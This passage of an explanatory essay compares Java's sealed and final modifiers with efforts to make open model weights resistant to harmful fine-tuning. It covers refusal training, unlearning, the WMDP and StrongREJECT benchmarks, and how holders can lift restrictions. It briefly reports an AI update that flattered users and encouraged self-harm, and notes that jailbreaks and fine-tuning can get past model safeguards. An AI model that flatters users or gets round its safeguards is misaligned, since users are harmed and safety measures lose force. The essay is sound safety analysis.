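# Sealed Classes and Tamper-Resistant Model Weights as Ways of Preventing Derivation

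## Classes, compilers and model weights

Sealed classes and tamper-resistant model weights are both attempts to let an author publish something for use while stopping others from building on it. In programming languages such as Java, the author of a class (a reusable unit of code) can declare it "sealed", so that only certain named classes may extend it, or "final", so that none may. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Some developers publish them, and researchers are looking for ways to prepare them so that people who download them cannot easily retrain the model for harmful purposes. In both settings, derivation means making something new from an existing artefact, such as a subclass from a class or a retrained model from released weights.

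OpenJDK's *JEP 409* (2021), the proposal that made sealed classes a permanent part of Java, describes the goal as a class that can be "widely accessible" but "not widely extensible". AI developers who release model weights would like them to have both properties, at least where extension is dangerous.

### Classes and inheritance

A class describes the data that a kind of object holds (its fields, in Java) and the operations it can carry out (its methods). A programmer who needs a new class that shares much with an existing one can derive it from that class instead of writing it from scratch. The dev.java tutorial *Inheritance* calls the new class the subclass and the existing one the superclass.

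```java
class Shape {
    String colour = "black";
    double area() { return 0; }
}

class Circle extends Shape {
    double radius = 2;
    double area() { return Math.PI * radius * radius; }
}
```

The words `extends Shape` make Circle a subclass of Shape. Circle inherits the field `colour`, adds the field `radius`, and overrides (replaces) the inherited method `area`. For a Circle of radius 2, `area` returns about 12.57 instead of 0. This is true even when the calling code refers to the object only as a Shape, because Java runs the subclass's version of the method, as dev.java's *Overriding and Hiding Methods* explains.

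Oracle's *Sealed Classes* gives code reuse as one of the primary purposes of inheritance, since a programmer gets fields and methods that somebody else has already written and debugged. But a subclass can also override the methods it inherits, which gives a library's author a reason to limit subclassing. Suppose a graphics library adds up the areas of all the shapes on a page by calling `area` on each one. If someone else writes a subclass whose `area` method returns a negative number, the total will be wrong even though the library's code hasn't changed. According to OpenJDK, the library's author wants clear code for known shapes and doesn't want to spend effort guarding against unknown ones.

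### Source code, compiler and runtime

The example above is source code, the text that a programmer writes and edits. Java's compiler, javac, translates a source file such as Shape.java into a class file, Shape.class, which holds the class as bytecode, according to dev.java's *Javac*. Bytecode is a sequence of simple instructions for a machine to read. This compiled form does not depend on any particular hardware or operating system, according to Oracle's specification of the Java Virtual Machine, so an author can compile a class once and send the result to anyone.

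The Java Virtual Machine is the runtime that executes class files, and it loads classes while a program is running. O'Reilly's *Loading, Linking, and Initializing* defines loading as finding the compiled form of a class by its name and creating the class from it. Linking then combines the class with the rest of the running program. Under Oracle's specification, the compiler should do nearly all type checking before the program runs. The runtime still makes some checks, because a class file may come from an old or faulty compiler, or someone may have altered it. For example, the compiler checks sealed classes, and the runtime checks them again when it loads a subclass.

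Often one person writes Shape, compiles it and publishes the class file. Somebody else, perhaps years later, writes Circle, compiles it against Shape.class without seeing Shape.java, and runs both classes on their own machine. Any rule about who may extend Shape therefore has to be distributed with the class file.

### Weights and gradient descent

An AI model also has a published form that only a machine can use, but nobody writes it by hand. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model's weights as the parameters that determine how it generates outputs. A small language model has several billion weights.

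Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Write θ for the weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry is the slope of the loss in that weight: how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. To lower the loss, the training program moves every weight a little way against its slope:

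θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one". The positive number η (eta) is the learning rate, and each use of the rule is one training step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so training programs commonly estimate it from a small batch of examples, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) describes. Researchers often count the steps of retraining that a safeguard withstands, though a step on a large batch takes more computation than one on a small batch.

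A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the loss be L(θ) = (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has the gradient 2(θ − 3). Start at θ = 5, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is also 4, and set the learning rate to 0.1. One step gives

θ ← 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6

and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring θ closer and closer to 3.

Much depends on the learning rate. At η = 0.001, the same step moves θ only to 4.996, and training is very slow. At η = 1, θ moves to 1, which is as far from 3 as before, then back to 5, and keeps alternating between the two. At η = 1.1, θ moves to 0.6, the loss rises to 5.76, and every further step raises it more. Large steps can fail because the gradient gives the slope only at the current point. *Machine Learning* (2025) derives the rule from an approximation, good for small steps, under which the loss falls by about η times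 the squared size of the gradient. In the example, this predicts a fall of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, and the actual fall was 1.44. The approximation fails at smaller learning rates where the loss curves more sharply. With L(θ) = 100(θ − 3)², a learning rate of 0.1 would move θ from 5 to −35.

### Fine-tuning, refusal training and unlearning

In pretraining, developers train a language model from scratch on an enormous body of text, and the model picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, with the same update rule. Because it starts from a model that is already capable, fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining took.

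Developers also use fine-tuning to add many of their safeguards, the properties of a model meant to prevent harmful use. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, for instance by showing it many such requests paired with refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls this the primary safeguard against malicious use. However, refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and a user can still reach it with a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusal.

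Unlearning goes after the knowledge: the developer trains the model to lose it. Li and colleagues did this with a loss in two parts,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget part is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text resembles that of a novice in the subject. The retain part is small when its internal activity on ordinary text stays close to that of the original model. The number α sets how much the retain part counts. Gradient descent on the sum is meant to make the model ignorant of one subject while preserving its other knowledge. If it works, a jailbreak gains the user little, because the model no longer has the knowledge the user wants. Li and colleagues had in mind mainly companies that keep their weights private. They noted that users able to fine-tune a model could put hazardous knowledge back even if its developer had kept that knowledge out of pretraining.

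### Open weights and models behind a server

Whether an outsider can apply the update rule to a model depends on who has the weights. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model only through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and patch or withdraw the model. It gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some companies also let customers fine-tune through the API, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider still controls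 the process and can add defences during or after the training.

Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Whoever downloads them becomes a holder, with a copy they can change and run with tools of their choice. Filters are little help because they are separate programs that a holder can leave out. The developer also cannot take the model back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and those copies would keep working if OpenAI stopped offering it. OpenAI trained the model to follow its safety policies by default, but held in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

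Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Open models let outsiders do safety research without a company's permission, and they spread power more widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best proprietary models.

### Three tests

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. It is a proxy because Li and colleagues wrote questions about material that leads up to or borders on the dangerous knowledge, to avoid publishing the knowledge itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is harder to interpret, since a model may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them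 into a working plan. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, while later work, including *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), uses a set of 3,668.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing again scores 25%. Researchers who study safeguards use MMLU to check whether a safeguard has harmed the model's general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues mention the extreme case of a developer who overwrites the weights with noise, which would make the model strongly tamper-resistant but useless.

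Li and colleagues reported both scores for two models before and after unlearning:

| Model | WMDP biology, before | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell nearly to the level of guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by an average of 1.5 points in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger. Zephyr-7B did much worse, however, on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, which are harmless but closely related to the subjects Li and colleagues wanted to remove.

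StrongREJECT measures harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 requests that a model ought to refuse and had a second language model grade the answers by the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" each run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. An answer with 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625. Many earlier graders counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success for the attacker, even an incoherent one. Souly and colleagues found that this exaggerated the danger, because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

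## What the final and sealed modifiers forbid

A final class is one that no other class may extend. If the graphics library contains `final class Circle`, the compiler rejects `class Disc extends Circle`. Oracle's *Chapter 8. Classes*, part of the Java language specification, describes `final` as suitable for a class whose definition is complete and which needs no subclasses. Nobody can override the methods of a final class, because overriding requires a subclass. A class also can't be both final and abstract, because an abstract class leaves some of its methods for subclasses to write, and a final class can't have any.

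Other code can still create Circle objects, call their methods, and change any fields the author left public. Java also uses `final` for variables and methods. A final variable can be assigned only once, so a method that tries to assign a new value to its own final argument won't compile, as in an example from the tutorial site Baeldung. Subclasses can't override a final method, so an author can lock one method and leave the rest of the class open.

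### Sealed classes and the permits clause

To seal a class, its author writes `sealed` in the declaration and names the permitted subclasses after the word `permits`:

```java
public abstract sealed class Shape permits Circle, Rectangle, Sketch { ... }

public final class Circle extends Shape { ... }
public sealed class Rectangle extends Shape permits Square { ... }
public final class Square extends Rectangle { ... }
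public non-sealed class Sketch extends Shape { ... }
```

If somebody else writes `class Hexagon extends Shape`, the compiler rejects it because Hexagon isn't on the list. If the subclasses are in the same source file as Shape, the author can leave out the `permits` clause, and the compiler works out the list from the file. Sealing works the same way for interfaces, which are Java types that mainly list the methods a class must supply.

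Java places three constraints on permitted subclasses. One is that they must be in the same module as the sealed class. A module is a named group of packages, and a package is a named group of classes. If the author doesn't use modules, the subclasses must be in the same package as the sealed class. Oracle explains that the sealed class and its subclasses must name each other, which classes in different modules cannot do. Oracle also considers the rule good practice because one developer or team should maintain the whole hierarchy. An author therefore can't use `permits` to let a trusted partner extend the class from the partner's own module.

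Every permitted subclass must also extend the sealed class directly. Square cannot appear in Shape's list, because it extends Rectangle.

Every permitted subclass must be `final`, `sealed` or `non-sealed`. `Circle` is final, so its branch of the hierarchy ends there. `Rectangle` is sealed and has its own list of permitted subclasses. `Sketch` is non-sealed, so anyone may extend it, and OpenJDK points out that a sealed class cannot prevent its permitted subclasses from being declared `non-sealed`. Java requires an explicit choice so that nobody opens part of a sealed hierarchy to extension by accident.

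The modifiers are easier to compare as sets. Write P(C) for the set of classes that may directly extend a class C. For an ordinary class with no sealed parent, P(C) includes any class that anyone might write. For a sealed class, P(C) is the author's list:

P(Shape) = {Circle, Rectangle, Sketch}

For a final class the set is empty, so P(Circle) = ∅. This is why OpenJDK treats `final` as a special case of sealing, with an empty list of permitted subclasses. However, Java has no syntax for an empty `permits` clause, and the compiler rejects a sealed class that has no permitted subclasses, so a programmer who wants an empty list has to write `final`.

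P(C) covers only direct subclasses. To find everything that could descend from Shape, a reader has to follow the hierarchy down from each class in P(Shape). Circle adds nothing, Rectangle adds Square, and Sketch can add any number of unknown classes.

### The same words in other languages

In C#, Microsoft's main language for its .NET platform, `sealed` means what `final` means in Java. A class that tries to extend a sealed one causes the error "cannot derive from sealed type". C# had no equivalent of Java's sealed classes until version 15, which added one under the name `closed`, according to Microsoft's *Announcing .NET 11* (November 10, 2026). Only classes in the same assembly, the compiled unit in which .NET developers distribute a library, may directly extend a closed class, and the class does not list them by name. Microsoft's design document for the feature, *Closed Hierarchies*, describes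 such a list as an alternative that could have included classes from other assemblies.

Kotlin's specification gives "closed" a second meaning, a class that nobody may extend. Kotlin classes are closed by default, and a programmer must mark a class `open` to allow ordinary subclassing. Kotlin's `sealed` is close to Java's. According to Kotlin's *Sealed classes and interfaces*, direct subclasses of a sealed class must be in the same module and package.

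Scala has a stricter rule. *E112*, its documentation of a compiler error, explains that only code in the same source file may extend a sealed class. Scala 3 also discourages code in other files from extending an ordinary class not marked `open`, but the compiler gives a warning rather than the error it gives for a sealed class.

C++ has had `final` since 2011, with the same meaning as in Java, but has no counterpart to `permits`. Swift also uses `final` in Java's sense. It also distinguishes `public` classes, which code in other modules can use but not extend, from `open` classes, which that code can also extend.

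| Language | Nobody may extend | Only nearby classes may extend directly | No modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | `final` | `sealed`: listed classes in the same module or package | Anyone may extend |
| C# | `sealed` | `closed`: same assembly | Anyone may extend |
| Kotlin | `final`, or no modifier | `sealed`: same module and package | Nobody may extend |
| Scala 3 | `final` | `sealed`: same source file | Anyone may extend, with a warning outside the source file |
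| Swift | `final` | `public`: same module | Same module may extend |
| C++ | `final` | No such modifier | Anyone may extend |

The modifier names in Dart, a language from Google, can be misleading. Dart's *Class modifiers reference* explains that `sealed` blocks extension from other libraries. The `final` modifier also blocks only other libraries, so a final class may still have subclasses in its own library.

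### Covering every case

Java's designers added sealed classes mainly to help with code that treats each kind of object differently. Java already had enums, which are classes with a fixed list of values, such as the names of the planets, and the compiler could check that code handled every value. The designers wanted the same check for a fixed list of kinds of object.

Java's older tools couldn't make a class available to everyone while limiting who could extend it. A programmer could make a class final, or could hide it inside its package so that only classes in the same package could extend it. Java's own library does the latter with AbstractStringBuilder, a hidden class containing text-appending code that two public classes share. Hiding works well for sharing code, but if a graphics library hid its Shape class, users could not write a method that accepts any Shape, because their code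 could not refer to the class. Making Shape public would solve that problem, but without sealing, anyone could then extend it.

Suppose that a user of the library wants to compute the length of a shape's outline:

```java
double outline(Shape s) {
    return switch (s) {
        case Circle c    -> 2 * Math.PI * c.radius;
        case Rectangle r -> 2 * (r.width + r.height);
        case Sketch k    -> k.penDistance();
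    };
}
```

The `switch` picks the line that matches the kind of object in `s`. For a Circle of radius 3, it returns about 18.85. A Square matches the Rectangle line because every Square is a Rectangle. The lines for Circle, Rectangle and Sketch cover all of Shape's permitted subclasses, so the compiler doesn't require a line for "anything else". If the programmer deletes the Rectangle line, the compiler reports an error.

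If Shape were not declared `abstract`, a program could create a plain Shape that is not a Circle, a Rectangle or a Sketch, and the three lines would no longer cover every case. C# avoids this problem by automatically making every closed class abstract, and Kotlin does the same for sealed classes.

Before Java had this kind of switch, which became a permanent feature in version 21, programmers wrote a chain of tests: if the object is a Circle, do this; otherwise, if it is a Rectangle, do that. The compiler can't check whether such a chain is complete. The programmer has to add a last branch for objects that match none of the tests, and if someone later deletes the Rectangle test by mistake, that branch handles rectangles without any warning. Goetz (2019) observed in *JEP 360*, the first proposal for sealed classes, that a missing test is easy to spot when there are three subclasses but not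 when there are 10 or 20.

The check also helps when the library grows. If its author adds Ellipse to Shape's list, every switch like the one above stops compiling until someone adds a case for ellipses. (The C# compiler only gives a warning.) This is useful inside a single project, but in a published library, a new subclass can break other people's code. Microsoft lists this as a drawback of closed classes and advises authors to consider the long-term commitment before publishing one.

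### Changes in a base class

An author may also forbid subclassing in order to stay free to change a class later. Suppose the graphics library has an ordinary class called Page, and a user wants to count the shapes that a program adds to it:

```java
class Page {
    void add(Shape s) { ... }
    void addAll(List<Shape> shapes) { ... }
}

class CountingPage extends Page {
    int count = 0;
    void add(Shape s) {
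        count++;
        super.add(s);
    }
    void addAll(List<Shape> shapes) {
        count += shapes.size();
        super.addAll(shapes);
    }
}
```

`super` calls Page's own version of a method. In the first release of the library, Page's `addAll` puts the shapes straight into storage. A program that adds three shapes with `addAll` gets a correct count of 3.

In the second release, the library's author changes `addAll` to call `add` once for each shape. Page behaves the same for everyone who uses it directly. But Java runs the subclass's version of `add`, so CountingPage counts three shapes in `addAll` and each of them again in `add`, for a total of 6. CountingPage's own code hasn't changed, and it still compiles without errors.

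To protect such subclasses, Page's author would have to promise never to change which of the class's methods call which others. Scala's *adhocExtensions* calls such a promise an internal contract between a class and its extensions. Under Scala's rules, only open classes need one, and the inner workings of all other classes may change freely.

### Guarantees that other code relies on

Java's String class, which holds text, is final, and none of its public methods change a String's text after it is created. Much other code depends on this. For example, a program might receive a file name from code it doesn't trust, check that the name refers to a permitted folder, and then open the file. If anyone could subclass String, the untrusted code could supply an object that gives a harmless name during the check and a different one when the program opens the file. Because String is final, the program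 can rely on getting an ordinary String, as long as the compiler and runtime enforce the rule.

Objects of a final class can still change. StringBuilder, another of Java's text classes, is also final, but its methods exist to change the text. A program that checked a file name in a StringBuilder could find a different name there a moment later. Making a class final prevents subclasses from changing its behavior, but the author still has to write the class itself so that it behaves as promised.

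### Should classes be closed by default?

When deciding whether to seal a class, C# programmers are advised by Microsoft to consider what others could gain by customising it and the risk that their changes would stop it from working properly. Languages differ in their defaults, and in Java anyone may extend a class unless its author restricts it.

Joshua Bloch argued against relying on that default in *Effective Java*, a widely read book of advice on the language. Baeldung cites his recommendation to design and document a class for inheritance or else prohibit it. Designing for inheritance takes considerable work. Page's author would have to document how `addAll` uses `add` and avoid less obvious problems too. When a program creates a subclass object, the superclass sets up its part first. If the superclass calls an overridden method then, the method runs before the subclass's fields have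 their values, a problem Kotlin's guide to inheritance warns about. It isn't safe to extend a class whose author has done none of this work.

Kotlin made Bloch's advice the default. In *Classes final by default*, a discussion on Kotlin's forum, one developer defended the decision by saying that most of the classes in their own C#, Java and Kotlin code were final anyway, and that marking old classes final had exposed several bugs. If a program contains an instruction to treat a Circle as an unrelated type, such as Printable, the compiler has to allow it if some future subclass of Circle might also be Printable. Once Circle is final, the compiler can report that the instruction will never succeed. Microsoft mentions a smaller benefit, that calls to the members of a sealed class can run slightly faster.

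However, some people have good reasons to extend classes that weren't designed to be extended. Testers often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in object that returns preset results, and many testing tools make mocks by generating subclasses. Some frameworks, such as Spring for Java and Kotlin, also generate subclasses of their users' classes. A programmer who finds a bug in someone else's library may be able to work around it by overriding one method instead of waiting for a new release.

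Scala's designers accepted that mocking and bug fixes can justify an unplanned extension. To avoid the warning, the programmer has to turn on a language feature called `adhocExtensions`, which a single compiler option can do for a whole test suite. In the proposal's public discussion, *SIP public review*, its defenders described workarounds for bugs as hacks that make up for a library's poor design, and thought it reasonable to make programmers request them explicitly. One library author found the protection too weak and suggested turning the warning into an error.

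The strength of the complaint depends on the class. A test rarely needs a mock Circle, because it can create a real one, but it may well need a stand-in for a class that charges credit cards. The author can make that class final and still help testers by publishing an interface with the same methods. Users then write their code for the interface, and a test supplies its own version. But this doesn't help a programmer who has found a bug in the final class and must write a wrapper, copy the code or wait for the author to fix it. The case for sealing is strong for classes like Shape, which list the kinds of data a program handles, but Scala's warning seems a better default than a prohibition for classes that do complicated work and may contain mistakes.

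### Wrappers, reopened branches and copies

All these modifiers forbid one particular way of building on a class. A wrapper reuses a final class without extending it:

```java
class LabelledCircle {
    private final Circle circle = new Circle();
    String label = "";
    double area() { return circle.area(); }
}
```

This compiles even though Circle is final, because LabelledCircle only contains a Circle and passes requests on to it. This is still derivation in the broad sense. But the programmer can't use the wrapper in Circle's place, because a LabelledCircle is not a Circle or any other Shape, so `page.add` will not accept one.

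A wrapper is also less likely to break when the library changes. If CountingPage contained a Page instead of extending it, the count would be 3 in both releases, because Page's `addAll` would call Page's own `add`. This is why authors who forbid subclassing usually don't object to wrappers.

Because Sketch is non-sealed, anyone can write `class Scribble extends Sketch` and give it an `area` method that returns −5. Every Scribble is still a Sketch, so the switch that computes outlines still covers every shape, and OpenJDK relies on this when it allows non-sealed subclasses. But the page's total area will be wrong, just as it would if Shape had never been sealed. A single non-sealed branch therefore removes any guarantee about how shapes behave, even though the list of cases remains complete.

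In Java, outside code can freely extend a subclass of a sealed class only if the subclass is marked `non-sealed`, whereas in C# a subclass of a closed class is open by default. In Microsoft's example, a closed class `JobStatus` has an unmarked subclass `Failed`, which a programmer in another assembly extends with `RetryableFailed`. The Scala guideline *Make subtypes of sealed types final* recommends marking such subclasses final because most people wrongly assume that sealing a type covers its whole hierarchy. The risk is lower in Kotlin, where unmarked subclasses are final by default.

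Copying the source code avoids the restriction. Someone who has Circle.java can paste the text into a new file, rename the class, delete the word `final` and extend the result. The compiler will reject the copy if it still extends the library's Shape, because Shape's `permits` clause doesn't list it, and the library's methods won't accept the copy if it doesn't extend Shape. But someone who has the source of the whole library can copy all of it and edit the `permits` clause.

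## Who enforces the restriction, and on whom

A `sealed` or `final` modifier is a declared restriction, a prohibition written into an artefact that takes effect only when some tool reads it and refuses to proceed. In Java the compiler and the runtime both do this, and they often run on different people's machines. Suppose the graphics library permits only Circle, Rectangle and Sketch to extend Shape, and a programmer who doesn't work on the library writes one more class:

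```java
public final class Triangle extends Shape { ... }
```

### Compiling Triangle against the published library

The programmer has the library in compiled form and runs javac on Triangle.java. Because Triangle extends Shape, javac reads the list of permitted subclasses in Shape.class. Triangle isn't on the list, so javac reports an error and produces no Triangle.class. The programmer loses a minute or two, and nobody else sees the mistake. The programmer can still put a Shape inside a wrapper, extend Sketch (which is open), or ask the library's author to add triangles.

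### Loading a Triangle compiled elsewhere

Sometimes a Triangle.class exists anyway. The programmer may have compiled it against the library's first release, before the author sealed Shape in the second. Or the programmer's compiler may not have checked for the restriction. In September 2020 a GitHub user, xuwei-k (2020), reported that Scala's compiler had accepted a Scala class that extended a sealed Java class. The program failed when it ran, with a message that the class "cannot inherit from sealed class".

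That message came from the Java runtime, which makes its own check. When javac compiles Shape, it writes the list of permitted subclasses into Shape.class as a PermittedSubclasses attribute, and it does so even if the author left out the `permits` clause. In the layout that OpenJDK specifies, the attribute has a two-byte reference to its own name, a four-byte length, a two-byte count and a two-byte reference for each permitted class. For n classes that makes

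2 + 4 + 2 + 2n = 8 + 2n bytes

so Shape's attribute takes up 14 bytes. (The names are in a table elsewhere in the file.) There is no separate flag for "sealed"; a class is sealed if its file has this attribute. Circle.class contains no matching mark of permission, so the whole restriction sits in Shape's file.

When the program first needs Triangle, the runtime opens Triangle.class and finds that the superclass is Shape. It loads Shape, if it hasn't already, and looks for Triangle's name in the attribute. The name isn't there, so the runtime throws an IncompatibleClassChangeError and doesn't load Triangle.

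A name check alone would be easy to fool, because a Java program can have several class loaders (the parts of the runtime that find and create classes), and two loaders can each create a class called Circle. OpenJDK's *VM support for sealed classes*, written for the first preview of the feature, therefore also required a subclass to come from the same loader and module as its sealed superclass. This stops an outsider from bringing in a false Circle through their own loader. But someone who can replace Circle.class inside the library can still get past the check, because the runtime has no record of what the real Circle contained.

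The runtime checks a single flag to enforce the restriction on a final class. Until Java 16, it reported a violation as a VerifyError, as if the subclass's bytecode were malformed. OpenJDK's *Change 'final' error checks to throw ICCE* explains that the check was not part of verification and that runtimes were already making it earlier, during loading. Java 16 therefore changed the error to IncompatibleClassChangeError, partly so that `final` and `sealed` would behave alike. The same document repeats the language specification's advice against making a class final once it is widely distributed, because existing subclasses will stop loading.

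The compiler reports the error to whoever writes the subclass, but the runtime reports it at load time to whoever runs the program, who may not have written any code. Suppose a shop runs a drawing program that includes Triangle, and the shop's administrator installs the new release of the graphics library. The program then fails on the shop's computer when somebody draws the first triangle, possibly hours after it starts.

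### Rebuilding Shape without the modifier

Now suppose the programmer has the library's source. They can delete `sealed` and the `permits` clause from Shape.java and recompile the library. They must also delete `non-sealed` from Sketch, because Java allows that modifier only on a class with a sealed parent. Circle and Rectangle need no changes.

The new Shape.class has no PermittedSubclasses attribute, so it no longer contains a restriction. The compiler therefore accepts Triangle and the runtime loads it, although the programmer has not modified either tool.

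Once Shape is no longer sealed, the compiler can't verify that cases for Circle, Rectangle and Sketch are enough, so the `switch` that computes the length of a shape's outline won't compile. A copy of that method compiled earlier will still run, but it will throw an exception when it receives a Triangle. A more careful programmer would leave Shape sealed, add Triangle to the `permits` clause, and use the compiler's errors to find each `switch` that needs a new case.

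### Who checks in other languages

Microsoft's .NET is as strict as Java about classes that nobody may extend. If a compiler other than C#'s allows a subclass of a `sealed` class, the .NET runtime's type loader throws a TypeLoadException when it prepares the subclass for use.

In C++, only the compiler enforces `final`. A C++ library usually reaches its users as machine code together with header files, which are source text containing the class declarations, including the word `final`. A user who deletes that word from their copy can compile a subclass, and neither the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into a program, nor the operating system checks for it. The program may still misbehave, because a C++ compiler can turn a call to a final class's method into a direct call to the only version that could exist. If the library's machine code contains such calls, they will skip the new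 subclass's version of the method.

Python has the weakest form. An author can put a decorator, a label above a class, to say that nobody should extend it:

```python
from typing import final

@final
class Circle:
    ...

class Disc(Circle):
    ...
```

This program runs because Python marks Circle as final but doesn't enforce the restriction. Only an external type checker, such as mypy, reports Disc as an error, so a programmer who doesn't use one may never find out. Python's designers could have made the runtime enforce the restriction, as it does for a few built-in types. For example, trying to extend `bool`, Python's type for true and false, causes an immediate error.

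| Language and modifier | Checked before the program runs by | Checked while the program runs by |
|---|---|---|
| Java, `final` and `sealed` | Compiler | Runtime, when it loads the subclass |
| C#, `sealed` | Compiler | .NET type loader |
| C++, `final` | Compiler | Nothing |
| Python, `@final` | Optional type checker | Nothing |

The ranking matters most when people combine code from different compilers or different years, as with the Scala class above. Anyone who can rebuild the restricted class can remove the restriction in any of the four languages by deleting one or two words from the source, so the ranking doesn't matter to them.

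### Official tools that reopen classes

Some tools that lift these restrictions come from the makers of the languages. JetBrains, the company behind Kotlin, publishes a compiler plugin called all-open. A programmer specifies an annotation (a label attached to classes in the source), and the plugin makes every class with that label `open`. This lets Spring generate subclasses of Kotlin classes that would otherwise be final. The plugin doesn't override an explicit `final`, and it works only on source that the programmer is compiling, so it can't open classes in a compiled library.

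Mockito, a popular Java testing tool, used to create mocks by generating subclasses, so it couldn't mock a final class. Since version 5, it has by default altered the methods of the loaded class instead, using Java's interface for agents, which are programs that can inspect and change other code as it runs. OpenJDK's *JVM TI Specification for sealed classes* prohibits an agent that redefines a loaded class from changing its list of permitted subclasses. However, an agent that is present from the start can alter the bytes of Shape.class before the runtime first loads it.

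Java's launcher also has an option, `--patch-module`, that replaces chosen classes in a module with the user's own versions. It exists for testing and debugging. A user could supply the rebuilt Shape this way without changing the library's files.

### Final fields and "integrity by default"

For two decades Java had a much wider gap in another use of `final`. A program may assign a final field only once, but deep reflection, a set of methods for examining and changing objects regardless of their access rules, could overwrite it. In an example from *JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025), a constructor sets a final field to 100, and a few lines of outside code then change it to 200 and then to 300.

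The designers of Java 5 had allowed this on purpose for serialization libraries, which turn objects into bytes for storage or transmission and later rebuild them. According to Foojay's *Finally final* (2026), these libraries usually rebuild an object by creating an empty one without running its constructor, or any checks in it, and then filling in the fields one at a time, final or not. Pressler and Buckley now call it a poor choice to have allowed this without restriction. Little code changes final fields this way, but any code could, so neither programmers nor the runtime can rely on any final field keeping its value, and the runtime has to forgo optimizations that depend on that.

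The remedy is part of a wider policy that Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, call integrity by default. They illustrate it with a counter class that should only hold even numbers. Its number is in a private field, and its methods add or subtract two. If a serialization library rebuilds a counter from a file that contains the number 7, and writes 7 straight into the field, the next increment gives 9. The counter's code is correct and no one has attacked the program, yet every part of it that relies on even numbers may now go wrong. Finding the cause could mean reading all the application's code, including libraries that other libraries brought in.

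Under the policy, Java enforces its own rules unless somebody lifts them explicitly for a whole application. Restrictions arrive in stages, so that old programs don't suddenly fail. Buckley (2026), in *JEP 500*, a set of slides, compares the plan for final fields with Java's earlier restriction on access to its internal classes:

| Default behaviour | Access to Java's internals | Overwriting final fields |
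|---|---|---|
| Allow it, with a warning | JDK 9 | JDK 26 |
| Throw an exception | JDK 16 | No release named |
| Throw an exception, and ignore the temporary option that restored the old behaviour | JDK 17 | No release named |

The earlier change took four years, from 2017 to 2021. The one for final fields is still at the warning stage, which began in March 2026 with version 26 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), the package that contains the compiler and runtime. JDK 27 followed on September 15 with nine enhancements, according to Inside Java's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026). None of them replaces the warning with an exception, and neither do the six that InfoQ (2026) listed in August for JDK 28, due in March 2027. On November 26, Foojay still gave "warn" as the default and advised developers to try the stricter setting now, since anything that breaks under it would break later anyway.

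As a narrow exception, serialization libraries can use a special interface to set final fields while rebuilding an object, but only if the object's class has declared that it supports serialization. Foojay's article is about Tentackle, a framework whose developers decided against using the interface because it still bypasses constructors.

### Who may grant an exception

Exceptions to a Java restriction can come from several people. Shape's author grants one by adding a name to the `permits` clause, and the author of Sketch did so by writing `non-sealed`. With final fields, the exception comes from the person who assembles or launches the application, through an option such as

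`java --enable-final-field-mutation=M1,M2 ...`

where M1 and M2 are the modules whose code may overwrite final fields. This option is meant to remain after the temporary ones have gone.

Library developers can't give themselves this permission. Pressler and colleagues reason that an application's developer, unlike a library's, answers to the application's users. They also argue that including a library doesn't amount to consent, because the application's developer may not know that the library uses such methods, or even that it is there as an indirect dependency.

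The class's author cannot block changes to its final field either. Pressler and Buckley considered an option that would name the modules whose fields may change, but preferred to name the modules that make the changes, because those contain the code that needs fixing. Under either option, the application's developer can overrule the author's `final`. That seems right for a policy meant to protect whoever is responsible for the finished program, but it also means that Java's strictest enforcement still leaves the decision to the person who runs the software.

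### The argument about holders

Anyone who has a copy of the source code or has downloaded the model weights is a holder. The three versions of the Triangle example suggest a general argument about how a declared restriction can affect holders.

1. A declared restriction is text in an artefact, or the compiled equivalent of that text.
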